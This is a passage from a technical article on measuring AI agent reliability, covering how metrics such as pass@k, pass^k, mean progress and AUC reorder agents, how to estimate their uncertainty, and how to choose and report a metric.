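| Mistral Nemo | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

GPT-4o leads or ties for the lead on every metric. GPT-5's rank changes the most, from fifth on mean progress to third on maximum progress and MaxAUC and tied for first on pass@8. Its results varied widely between trials of the same task, and taking the best of eight discards the poor ones. But it overtook GPT-4.1 on pass@8 by only one task, solving 35 of 37 (0.95) to GPT-4.1's 34.

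GPT-4.1 falls from second on MaxAUC to fourth on MaxPPT. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large both overtake it, although neither has higher mean or maximum progress.

Rankings also depended on the metric in 25 retail tasks from τ2-bench, where the researchers ran 20 trials per task with five of the models. With the expert user, GPT-4.1 had the highest mean progress, 0.92, but ranked fourth on pass@20. It solved 23 of the tasks at least once, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each solved all 25 at least once.

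On the easy airline tasks with the expert user, the ranking of GPT-4o mini and Mistral Large depends on the metric. GPT-4o mini has the higher mean progress (0.70 against 0.65), Mistral Large has the higher MaxAUC (0.96 against 0.85), and they tie on MaxPPT at 0.60. Chong and colleagues take this as a sign that Mistral Large made faster progress in the early turns.

There are too few tasks to support much interpretation. The results imply that only five tasks were easy, because under τ2-bench's own grading GPT-4o had a perfect record on just one of the full set of 21 tasks, and that one made up 20% of the easy tasks. GPT-4o mini's scores are consistent with it fully solving four of the five easy tasks at least once and never getting past half of the fifth. Its AUC on the fifth task could not exceed 0.5, so that task probably explains most of its deficit in MaxAUC.

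MaxAUC and MaxPPT disagree about Mistral Nemo and GPT-4o mini on the same five tasks when the simulated user gives vague instructions.

| | Mean progress | Maximum progress | MaxAUC | MaxPPT | pass@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Mistral Nemo ranks last of the six models on every metric except MaxPPT, where it ranks fourth. It never solved two of the five tasks, so its higher rank on MaxPPT is probably due to quick partial results.

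### When the simulated user also changes

Chong and colleagues also compare their rankings with those from τ2-bench's original method. The table shows how many of the 21 airline tasks each agent solved at least once in 20 trials.

| Model | Original method | New method, expert user | New method, non-expert user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| Mistral Large | 15 | 18 | 16 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14 | 13 | 16 |
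| GPT-4o | 12 | 17 | 15 |
| Mistral Nemo | 9 | 18 | 8 |

Mistral Nemo ranks last under the original method but ties for first in the expert-user results. Five of the ten pairs of agents switch order between these two rankings. No pair switches order between the original method and the non-expert-user results, although one pair becomes tied.

All three columns report pass@20, so the metric cannot explain the differences between them. The new trials used a different simulated user, and a language model graded the conversations in place of the original checks. Both new columns use this grading method, so the simulated user's instructions are the most likely reason that Mistral Nemo solved 18 tasks in one and 8 in the other.

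Chong and colleagues cite the differences between frameworks as a reason to report AUC and PPT as well as success rates. The comparison is a good reason to test agents with more than one kind of user, but it can't show that AUC and PPT measure something pass@k misses. The comparisons within a single set of trials are better evidence for that.

### How many pairs change places

The table counts reversals among all pairs of agents, using each study's published scores. Ties do not count as reversals. Both metrics in each row come from the same trials.

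| Results | Number of pairs | Change of metric | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business tasks (Li and colleagues) | 153 | Mean success to perfect records | 12 (8%) |
| | 153 | Mean success to pass@20 | 22 (14%) |
| | 153 | Perfect records to pass@20 | 32 (21%) |
| HumanEval+ (Li and colleagues) | 28 | Mean success to perfect records | 3 (11%) |
| Office and conversation tasks (Ye and colleagues) | 91 | Average score to pass^3 | 5 (5%) |
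| | 91 | Average score to pass@3 | 6 (7%) |
| Image and video tasks (Ye and colleagues) | 36 | Average score to pass^3 | 8 (22%) |
| | 36 | Average score to pass@3 | 5 (14%) |
| Airline, retail and ToolSandbox tasks (Chong and colleagues) | 80 | Mean progress to pass@k | 17 (21%) |
| | 80 | Mean progress to maximum progress | 14 (18%) |
| | 80 | Mean progress to MaxAUC | 13 (16%) |
| | 80 | Mean progress to MaxPPT | 14 (18%) |

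The 80 pairs in the last group include each pair of models twice for each set of tasks, once with each kind of user. The airline results cover all 21 tasks.

The percentages partly depend on which agents the researchers included. Four of the 18 agents on the business tasks had no perfect records, and they had the four lowest mean success rates, so no pair that includes one of them could reverse between mean success and perfect records. Reversals are much more common among the six leading agents in the first table of this section. Of their 15 pairs, 4 change places between mean success and perfect records, 9 between mean success and pass@20, and 11 between perfect records and pass@20. The choice of metric is therefore more likely to affect a buyer choosing among the best agents than the full table suggests.

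A few unusual agents can account for most of the reversals. Of the 12 pairs of agents ranked differently by mean success and by perfect records, 7 include Claude Opus 4.6 and another 3 include GPT-6 Astra. If the mean success of Claude Opus 4.6 is really 37.9%, three of its reversals disappear, but it would then change places with the same three agents on pass@20.

Many of the other reversals involve very small differences. On the office and conversation tasks, five pairs change places between average score and pass^3, and in all five the average scores are within one point. On the image and video tasks, seven of the eight reversals depend on a difference of one or two tasks in pass^3.

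Other choices in an evaluation can affect rankings as much as the metric does. In the experiments by Chong and colleagues, switching from the expert to the non-expert user reverses the order of 7 of 40 pairs (18%) on mean progress, about the same share as switching metrics. The type of task can have a larger effect. Among the six leading agents that Li and colleagues tested, 7 of the 15 pairs change order on mean success between the retail and hotel-booking tasks. Claude Opus 5 ranks second of the six in retail and last in booking.

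Changing the pass mark can also change the ranking. When Ye and colleagues varied it, they found a Kendall correlation of at least 0.89 for pass^3. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs of models in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. With 14 models and no ties, a correlation of 0.89 means that about 5 of the 91 pairs switched order. As many pairs switch order on the office and conversation tasks when pass^3 replaces the average score.

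## Telling a real ranking change from noise

When two agents swap ranks after a change of metric, the swap may reflect a real difference between them or luck on a few tasks. An evaluator runs only a few trials of each task, so the observed success rate c/n is a rough estimate of the true rate p. A benchmark also contains only some of the tasks an agent might meet, and a different selection could favour a different agent. Running more trials per task reduces only the first source of error, while adding tasks reduces both.

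### Few trials and few tasks

For M tasks with n trials each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of mean success as

(τ² + E[p(1 − p)]/n) / M

Here τ² is the variance of p across tasks (the v of an earlier section, unrelated to the threshold in Cover@τ), and E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance of a single trial. The square root of the whole expression is the *standard error*. The estimate plus or minus about two standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval.

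Milletarì and Kundu simulated a benchmark of 20 tasks, drawing each task's success probability at random between 0 and 1, and ran 20 trials per task. The mean success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 results as independent gives a standard error of only 2.5 points, which would be correct for 400 different tasks run once each.

More trials would not have helped much. With 20 tasks of this kind, the formula gives a standard error of 11.2 points for one trial per task, 6.8 for 20 and 6.5 for an unlimited number.

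The 7.3-point standard error applies to claims about other tasks of the same kind. If the evaluator only wants to know how the agent performs on these 20 tasks, differences between tasks add no uncertainty and the standard error is 2.0 points. The pooled figure is therefore wrong for both purposes. The formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws from a larger population. Benchmark designers often choose tasks deliberately or write several versions of one problem, and more trials cannot correct an unrepresentative mix.

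### Comparing agents on the same tasks

Tasks that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for others, so subtracting one agent's results from another's task by task cancels much of the variation between tasks. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the per-task differences divided by √M, where M is the number of tasks.

Suppose two agents each make ten attempts at 100 tasks. Each agent succeeds in about half its attempts, the variance of its success probability across tasks (τ²) is 0.08, and the two agents' success probabilities have a correlation of 0.9. The standard error of the difference is 4.4 points if the evaluator ignores the pairing by task and 2.2 points if the evaluator uses it. A five-point lead is just over one standard error in the unpaired calculation, which is weak evidence, but more than two in the paired one.

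The published standard error of a gap may cover only the noise between trials. Milletarì and Kundu report a 14.5-point gain for the trained Qwen3.8-27B on Thinkingbox's 104 banking support tasks, with a standard error of 1.2 points. The two means have standard errors of 3.0 and 3.4 points. The 1.2 points match what trial noise alone would produce, so they can be used to judge the gain on those 104 tasks. Estimating the gain on other banking requests also requires accounting for how much it varies from task to task.

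Paired tests also work for perfect records. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents three times on each task in OSWorld, a benchmark of work on a desktop computer. To compare two settings, they used McNemar's test, which counts the tasks that gain a perfect record and the tasks that lose one:

χ² = (gained − lost)² / (gained + lost)

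A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Many of these changes are due to chance alone. An agent with p = 0.8 passes all three trials 51% of the time, so two sets of three trials by the same agent would give different results on about half of such tasks. The test allows for this because chance produces gains and losses equally often.

When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost a net 20 perfect records and GPT-5 lost a net 10, but only Claude's loss was statistically significant. A net loss of 10 is significant only if no more than 26 tasks in total gained or lost a perfect record.

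The researchers also used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the number of successes on each task and so detects a rise from one success to two. After they rewrote the instructions to make the success criteria explicit, Kimi 2.5 succeeded in all three trials on a net nine more tasks, which was not a statistically significant gain. But its average number of successes per task rose significantly, by 0.14 out of three.

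Some published differences are too small to pass such a test, no matter which tasks account for them. Ye and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had perfect records on five more tasks than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The strongest case for Opus would be that it had perfect records on every task where Sonnet did, plus five others. Even then, the exact version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.06, because if the models were equally good, all five differences would favor the same model about 6% of the time.

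### The error in pass@k and pass^k

Hariri and colleagues list the lack of a variance formula among the weaknesses of pass@k. Milletarì and Kundu derive an exact one. For pass^k on one task, the variance of the unbiased estimate is

Σ_{r=1}^{k} [C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] · (p^(2k − r) − p^(2k))

The estimator averages over every subset of k trials, so its variance is the average covariance between two randomly chosen subsets. The term in square brackets is the probability that the two subsets share exactly r trials. Two such subsets contain 2k − r different trials, which all succeed with probability p^(2k − r). Their covariance is this probability minus p^(2k), the probability that every trial would succeed if the subsets had none in common.

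With ten trials and k = 2, two randomly chosen pairs are identical with probability 1/45 and share one trial with probability 16/45. For p = 0.3, the variance is

(1/45)(0.09 − 0.0081) + (16/45)(0.027 − 0.0081) = 0.0085

and the standard deviation is 0.09. Replacing p with 1 − p gives the variance for pass@k.

As k approaches n, the subsets overlap more, so averaging over them removes less noise. The table shows this for a task with p = 0.9 and ten trials.

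| k | Trials shared by two subsets, on average | True pass^k | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.59 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.48 |

With 10 trials, there is only one subset at k = 10, so there is nothing to average. Running 20 trials would lower the standard deviation at k = 10 to 0.29. On a task the agent rarely solves, pass^k and its standard deviation both shrink towards zero as k increases, but the standard deviation grows relative to pass^k. For p = 0.3, it rises from about half the true value at k = 1 to slightly more than the true value at k = 2.

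Evaluators don't know p, so they use c/n in the formula instead. This gives an error of zero whenever the agent succeeded in every trial or in none, even though p may not be exactly 1 or 0. For a whole benchmark, evaluators can avoid this problem with a simpler method. They estimate the metric on each task, then divide the standard deviation of those estimates across tasks by √M. The result includes both the noise between trials and the differences between tasks.

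Milletarì and Kundu also point to two anonymous manuscripts from 2026 on the uncertainty of these metrics, *Unbiased Pass@k and Pass^k Evaluation with Fewer Rollouts* and *Are Agent Reliability Rankings Real?*

### Why the best of all n trials is harder

The spread of the trial scores shows how uncertain their average is. The uncertainty of the best score among all n trials depends on how often the agent could have scored higher. The trials contain little information about that, because at most a few of them come from the top of the range.

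The ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the observed trials with replacement, does not solve this because it can never produce a score above the best one observed. In the flight-change example with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the maximum is 1.0 in about 68% of four-trial resamples and 0.4 or less in the rest. Even with many trials, the bootstrap maximum would still often equal the observed maximum, because the best trial appears in about 63% of resamples.

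An evaluator can instead resample whole tasks, keeping each task's maximum fixed. This gives a reasonable error estimate for maximum progress at k = n if the benchmark has many tasks, but it would be little use for the five easy airline tasks in the previous section. Running more than k trials also helps, because the estimator that Walder and Karkhanis extended to continuous scores can then average over several subsets of k trials.

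### When one pass@k curve overtakes another

The best-studied ranking change is between base language models and the same models after reinforcement learning, which makes their successful attempts more likely. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that the trained models were ahead at k = 1 but the base models had overtaken them by k = 256. They concluded that the training concentrates probability on solutions the base model could already find. Other researchers accepted that the curves crossed but attributed the crossing to the metric or to too little training.

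*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) tested whether apparent crossings between the pass@k curves of a trained model and its base model are real. Let D(k) be the trained model's pass@k minus the base model's on the same problems. A crossing means that D is positive at some k and negative at a larger one. Separate error bars at each k can't establish this, because checking hundreds of values of k gives many chances to find a false loss. The standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of checks, is too strict here because estimates at neighbouring values of k reuse the same attempts and are almost perfectly correlated.

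Yang therefore calculated a *simultaneous confidence band*, which has a 95% chance of containing the whole true curve:

D̂(k) ± w · s(k)/√M

Here D̂(k) is the average difference over the M problems, s(k) is the standard deviation of the per-problem differences, and w sets the width of the band. To find w, Yang multiplied each problem's deviation from the average by a random number from a normal distribution, using the same number at every k so that simulated errors at neighbouring values of k rise and fall together, as the real ones do. Yang recorded the largest error on the curve, measured in standard errors, in each of 4,000 simulations and set w to the 95th percentile of these values. A crossing counts only if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

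Yang applied this test to nine public trained models, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Six visibly fell behind their base models. Only one, a 7-billion-parameter model from the SimpleRL-Zoo series, met the criterion, and the top of its band was less than 0.1 percentage points below zero. None met it after a correction for the number of models tested, which is needed because nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of at least one false positive.

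These failures are not evidence that the crossings were false. For one of the models, ProRL-1.5B, Yang estimated that a real crossing of the fitted size would meet the criterion only 14% of the time in an experiment with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each. The experiment would need 8,000 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting even a loss.

Adding more problems is also a better use of attempts than running more trials per problem. In another simulation, 4,000 problems with 128 attempts each gave an 88% chance of detecting a loss, while 1,000 problems with 512 attempts each, the same total, gave 49%.

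### Token limits and the crossings that remain

The grader marks an answer wrong if it is cut off. Base models tend to write longer answers than their trained versions, so a tight length limit lowers their scores more. The table shows Yang's results for DeepScaleR-1.5B and its base model on the same 1,000 problems.

| Token limit | Base answers cut off | Trained answers cut off | D at k = 1 | D at the largest k | Crossing |
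|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 (k = 64) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) | Visible but not established |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) | Established |

More than half of the trained model's lead at k = 1 disappears when both models have room to finish. A limit can also put trained models at a disadvantage. On programming problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, two trained models had more answers cut off than their base model did and scored lower at every k.

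Half of the 1,000 problems came from DeepScaleR's training data, so Yang collected 1,060 new competition problems and fixed the analysis in advance. Each model made 128 attempts per problem, with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

| Trained model | D at k = 1 | D at k = 128 | Established crossing | First k at which the base leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes | Between 11 and 61 |
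| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes | Between 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No | Not established |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No | Not established |

The crossing is therefore real for two small models, but the evidence doesn't support one for two larger models. The models differ in their training, so size may not explain the difference. The losses are much smaller than the gains, and a user who makes fewer than ten attempts is better off with either small trained model.

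### Why training can lose problems

At k = 128, a problem counts as solved if any of 128 attempts worked. The base model solved 33 problems that DeepScaleR-1.5B never did, and DeepScaleR-1.5B solved about 12 that the base model never did. That net loss of about 21 problems accounts for DeepScaleR-1.5B's two-point deficit in the table.

In Yang's results, training seems to raise success on most hard problems but make the model fail a small minority. This spread lowers pass@k because the metric is concave in p, the success rate per attempt. For example, the base model solved two problems from the same competition in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Splitting the attempts into halves gave 53 and 52 successes out of 64 for the first problem, so chance cannot explain the gap. These results contradict the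 explanation that training raises success on easier problems and lowers it on all the hard ones.

On the lost problems, more than 99% of the trained models' answers were complete and in the right format. Between 51% and 58% of the answers to a lost problem were the same wrong answer. When Yang gave ProRL-1.5B the first 4,096 tokens of correct solutions to nine lost problems from an earlier experiment, it reached the right answer only 17% of the time.

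Yang reports that removing the lost problems from the data removes every crossing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because lost problems are by definition the ones that lower D(128), so it cannot be negative without them. Some of the losses may also be due to chance. If both models have a 1/128 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, each has about a 37% chance of failing all 128 attempts. When Yang gave ProRL-1.5B 4,352 attempts at each of 22 lost problems from an earlier run, it solved nine of them but never solved the other 13.

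*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) proposes that training can lose rare correct solutions partly because it compares small groups of attempts at the same problem, often eight. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a group of eight contains no correct attempt 92% of the time, so training rarely has a success to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates from other problems make the model's attempts less varied, which can eliminate those solutions. Zhou's method keeps the model close to its base version on problems that the base model rarely solves. In three training runs, this raised both pass@1 and pass@k at large k compared with ordinary training.

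If small groups were the main cause, larger ones should help. Yang trained versions of one base model with groups of 4, 8 and 16 attempts and tested them on 3,000 problems. They fell behind the base model at k = 214, 178 and 234 respectively, with no clear trend by group size. But this is a weak test of Zhou's explanation, because if each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a solution, even a group of 16 misses it about 85% of the time.

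Those three versions and a fourth still solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model at k = 4,096. The confidence band confirmed the crossing for only one of the four. A version trained instead on worked solutions finished 24 problems ahead of the base model, and its band stayed above zero throughout.

All of these crossings come from single answers to mathematics problems. Yang notes that the question remains open for agents that use tools over many turns. The trained Qwen3.8-27B agent's lead at k = 1 fades by k = 20, which fits the start of the pattern but does not establish a crossing.

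### Bayesian ranking

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri and colleagues argue that evaluators should stop ranking models by pass@k. With a uniform prior, under which every value of p is equally plausible, the estimate for task i is e_i = (c_i + 1)/(n + 2), and the benchmark score and its variance are

score = (1/M) Σ_i e_i

variance = (1/M²) Σ_i e_i(1 − e_i)/(n + 3)

For the invented airline agent, with 3, 5, 1 and 0 successes on four tasks with five trials each, the score is 46% and the standard deviation is 7 points. Unlike the trial-noise formula with c/n in place of p, this method leaves some uncertainty on tasks with no successes or no failures. But the standard deviation does not include the uncertainty from having only four tasks.

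Hariri and colleagues advise against declaring a winner when two models' intervals overlap. This rule is cautious because, for two models with equal uncertainty, it requires a gap about 40% larger than a test of the difference at the same level would. It also does not account for the pairing of tasks, but that matters less here because the variation between tasks is already excluded.

One study ran models 80 times on four sets of competition problems and measured how many trials each metric needed before its ranking matched the final one and stayed there. With 11 models, the Bayesian score needed 44 trials on average on one set and 27 on another, while the best version of pass@k needed about 70 and 49. On a third set, the Bayesian ranking had not settled after 80 trials. In a simulation with 30 questions and only two models, whose true mean success rates were 60.8% and 62.1%, the models were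 ranked correctly 84% of the time after 80 trials, and reaching 95% took about 200.

The comparison is flawed because it treats the ranking by mean success after 80 trials as the "final" ranking. If one model has the higher mean and another has the higher pass@8, even a perfect measurement of pass@8 would count as an error. In the simulation, all the metrics eventually gave the same ranking, so the slower convergence of pass@k there reflects noise. On the real problems, some of the disagreement may come from the metrics measuring different things.

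With the uniform prior, the Bayesian score always ranks models in the same order as mean success, and Hariri and colleagues credit the "Bayesian/avg procedure" with the stable rankings in their conference abstract. The Bayesian method therefore adds the interval but doesn't make the rankings steadier.

A developer who can check ten attempts and keep a working one still needs pass@10, even if mean success gives a more stable ranking. The same prior can also give an interval for pass@k.

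### Predicting pass@k beyond the number of trials

Measuring pass@k at large k takes many trials, so researchers often fit a curve to fewer trials and extend it. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that n trials per task generally do not determine pass@k for any k above n, even with an unlimited number of tasks.

An evaluator can't estimate pass@k from fewer than k trials per task, even by adding more tasks. In the invented example from an earlier section, agent A has a 50% chance of solving each task, while agent B always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others. If an evaluator runs each task once, both agents succeed on about 50% of tasks, however many tasks there are, but their pass@2 scores are 75% and 50%. With n trials per task, an evaluator can estimate only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ across tasks, where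 p is the agent's chance of solving a given task. When k is larger than n, pass@k also depends on the higher powers up to pᵏ.

A simple bound shows how wide the uncertainty can be. If q is the share of tasks with no success in n attempts, the share with no success in k attempts lies between

q^(k/n) and q

On Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra failed all 20 attempts on 147 of 507 tasks, so q is about 0.29. If we treat that share as exact, the agent's pass@100 could be between 71% and 99.8%. It would be 71% if those 147 tasks are impossible for the agent, and 99.8% if p is the same on every task.

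Using the full counts of successes narrows the range, sometimes greatly. Singh and Singh took public data with 10,000 attempts per problem and calculated what an evaluator with fewer attempts could have known about k = 1,000. With 16 attempts per problem, the highest possible failure rate was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and benchmark. With 64 attempts, the range shrank to about 3% of its value in two of the four cases and almost to a single value in another.

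Forecasts avoid this ambiguity by assuming a shape for the distribution of p. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) fits a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and makes extra attempts at hard problems. Its forecasts improve on earlier curve-fitting methods when data are limited, but no one can fully check the assumed shape against the data. On one set of school mathematics problems, Singh and Singh found that such a forecast understated the failure rate at k = 1,000 by a factor of at least 85. Nearly all the remaining failures came from one problem, which the model solved in 0.13% of attempts. It solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, and a smooth curve probably cannot represent such an outlier.

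Milletarì and Kundu cite another paper on these limits, Dewasurendra's *Extrapolation Is an Assumption* (2026).

Yang's experiment with 3,000 problems tested forecasting directly. Before the larger runs, Yang fitted a model to 256 attempts per problem and predicted D(k) up to k = 4,096. All 45 measured values fell inside the 90% intervals, but by k = 4,096 the intervals were about six points wide, roughly ten times the size of the effect. In the central forecast, the version trained on worked solutions also fell behind its base model at k = 2,875, which did not happen. With 256 attempts, a problem with p = 0.1% and one with p = 0.001% will both usually show no successes. With 4,096 attempts, the model would solve the first 98% of the time and the second only 4% of the time.

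## How to report an agent's reliability

The right metric depends on what happens after an agent succeeds or fails. The table matches the main metrics to the situations they suit.

| How the agent will work | Metric | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One unattended attempt at each job | Mean success | A customer has one conversation with an airline's agent |
| Several attempts, with a trustworthy check | pass@k | A programmer reruns an agent until its code passes good tests |
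| The same job repeated, where one failure spoils the series | pass^k | An agent runs a company's payroll every month |
| Unfinished work has value | Mean progress | An analyst takes over a half-built spreadsheet |
| Little time, or an unpredictable deadline | AUC | A dispatcher may need the best plan so far at any moment |
| Estimating the most an agent could do | Best of k (pass@k or maximum progress) | A government tests whether a model can carry out a cyberattack |

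Pass^k is easy to overuse, and mean success is the better measure of how an agent does on first attempts. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026) recommends pass^k for agents in production because they have to work on the first attempt without supervision. Its example is an agent with a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of about 34%, which correspond to p = 0.7. A customer who makes one request of that agent has a 70% chance of success. Mean success also determines the expected number of failures, which is 300 in 1,000 requests whether the failures are scattered or concentrated on a few tasks. Pass^k is more useful when every attempt in a series has to succeed, as with the payroll.

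If a user is equally likely to stop the agent at any moment within the budget, AUC is the progress they can expect when they stop it. If the deadline is fixed, average progress at the deadline is a more direct measure.

In tests for hazardous capabilities, an average can hide the most important result. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports a government test in which Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. But an attacker who can keep trying cares more about whether the model ever completes the attack, which the best closed models did in six and seven of ten attempts. The step counts are harder to interpret because later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

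### A choice that depends on costs

Suppose an airline is choosing between two of the hypothetical agents from an earlier section. Agent A has a 50% chance of solving any request on each attempt. Agent C always solves the same 60% of requests and never solves the others. Each attempt costs $1, and staff handle any request the agent leaves unsolved. The airline can check each attempt reliably and stops at the first success. The table shows the average cost per request.

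| Cost of an unsolved request | Agent A, one attempt | Agent A, up to three | Agent C, one attempt | Agent C, up to three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.80 | $2.60 |
| $10 | $6.00 | $3.00 | $5.00 | $5.80 |
| $50 | $26.00 | $8.00 | $21.00 | $21.80 |

With up to three attempts, agent A makes 1.75 attempts on average and leaves 12.5% of requests unsolved. If an unsolved request costs $10 in staff time, the average cost per request is 1.75 + 0.125 × 10 = $3.00. Agent A is cheaper than agent C when an unsolved request costs more than about $2.70, and agent C is cheaper below that. Without a reliable check, the airline could use only one attempt per request, and agent C would be cheaper at every price in the table.

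The choice changes again if failed attempts do damage. Suppose each failure costs a further $6 because the agent changes the wrong booking. Agent A makes an average of 0.875 failed attempts per request under the three-attempt policy, while agent C makes 0.4 with a single attempt. At $10 per unsolved request, agent A now costs $8.25 per request and agent C costs $7.40.

If the airline could predict which requests agent C will fail and send those straight to staff, the cost would fall to $4.60, because the airline wouldn't pay for wasted attempts or damage.

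### Choosing k and describing the test

For pass@k, k should be the number of attempts the user would really make. Another attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success, multiplied by the cost of leaving the request unsolved, exceeds the cost of the attempt. An evaluator can calculate the chance that an attempt succeeds after k failures from the published scores:

[pass@(k + 1) − pass@k] / (1 − pass@k)

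The invented airline agent with four tasks had a mean success rate of 45% and an estimated pass@2 of 57.5%. So when its first attempt fails, its second succeeds about 23% of the time, half the success rate of a first attempt. If each attempt costs $1, a second is worthwhile when leaving a request unsolved costs more than about $4.40.

For pass^k, k is the number of times the agent has to do the job correctly in the period that matters, such as 12 for a year of monthly payrolls. For a hazardous capability, k is the number of attempts an attacker could make, which may be small if a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

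A score is hard to interpret without the conditions of the test. A full statement for the airline agent might read: "The agent had a mean success rate of 45%, a pass@2 of 57.5% and a pass^2 of 32.5%. These are unbiased estimates from four tasks with five trials each. We limited each trial to 15 turns, set the temperature to 1.0 and reset the database before every trial. We counted timeouts as failures and judged success from the final database."

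Readers need the numbers of tasks and trials to judge how much luck could have affected the result. They also need the value of k, the temperature, the turn limit and the grader, because each can change the score. The reset rule shows whether earlier trials could have influenced later ones, and the timeout rule shows whether the agent got extra attempts.

The token budget deserves special attention on long tasks, because a fixed limit cuts off the longest ones. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert one minute, millions on a one-hour task and billions on a one-week task. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models over a range of token budgets instead of a single limit. The effect varies between benchmarks,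 and on a set of medical tasks every model stopped improving within the standard budget.

### What identical runs leave out

Suppose an agent correctly handles the request "Move my flight to Friday" in 20 of 20 trials. Those trials don't show whether it would also succeed if the user said "I need to be home by the weekend" or if the reservation service returned dates in a different format. Running the same test another 20 times would give a more precise estimate of the agent's success rate on that test, but the rate could be different for a different input.

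Success rates also don't measure how serious each failure is. Two agents may each fail one request in ten, even if one agent's failures leave a booking unchanged and the other's refund the wrong person.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics across them, based on practice in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing.

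| Dimension | Question | What the metrics cover |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way in identical runs? | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, resources used |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Accuracy with tool faults, altered data formats and reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
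| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? | Share of tasks without violations, and severity of violations |

If p̂_i is the observed success rate on task i and M is the number of tasks, outcome consistency is

(1/M) Σ_i (2p̂_i − 1)²

A task scores 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. The airline agent tried four tasks five times each and succeeded 3, 5, 1 and 0 times, so the tasks score 0.04, 1, 0.36 and 1, for an average of 0.6.

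If outcome consistency is calculated from the true success rate p instead of the observed rate, it equals 1 − 2 × (pass@2 − pass^2). An evaluator who reports pass@2 and pass^2 has therefore already given the same information.

Outcome consistency also depends on the number of runs, because of the same plug-in bias. With K runs per task, an agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 1/K on average, which is 0.2 for five runs and 0.05 for twenty. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public results page, explains that the team wanted to describe the runs it observed rather than estimate the underlying probability. That is reasonable, but scores based on different numbers of runs are not comparable.

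### Accuracy and reliability over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them.

The researchers ran each agent on every task five times, using temperature 0 except for reasoning models, which do not let users set the temperature. They then reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 0.2, and changed data formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They also used a language model to look for rule violations.

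Their overall reliability score, the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, improved only slightly over 24 months while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents tended to choose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order. Most coped well with tool faults, but rewording the instructions affected some much more than others.

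Across the 15 agents in the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges are hard to compare directly, partly because every agent scored at least 0.84 on robustness, which left little room for improvement on that part of the score.

The overall score can also be misleading because it rises with accuracy. It measures predictability with the Brier score, which here is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that claims 90% confidence on every task would score 0.32 with 16.7% accuracy and 0.83 with 80% accuracy, although in both cases its confidence gives no clue about which tasks it will fail. The least and most accurate agents in the tracker scored 0.43 and 0.81, respectively.

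Discrimination is a better test of this. It is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The least accurate agent scored 0.57 and the most accurate scored 0.54. The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy therefore still holds despite this objection, and the overall score may overstate the improvement.

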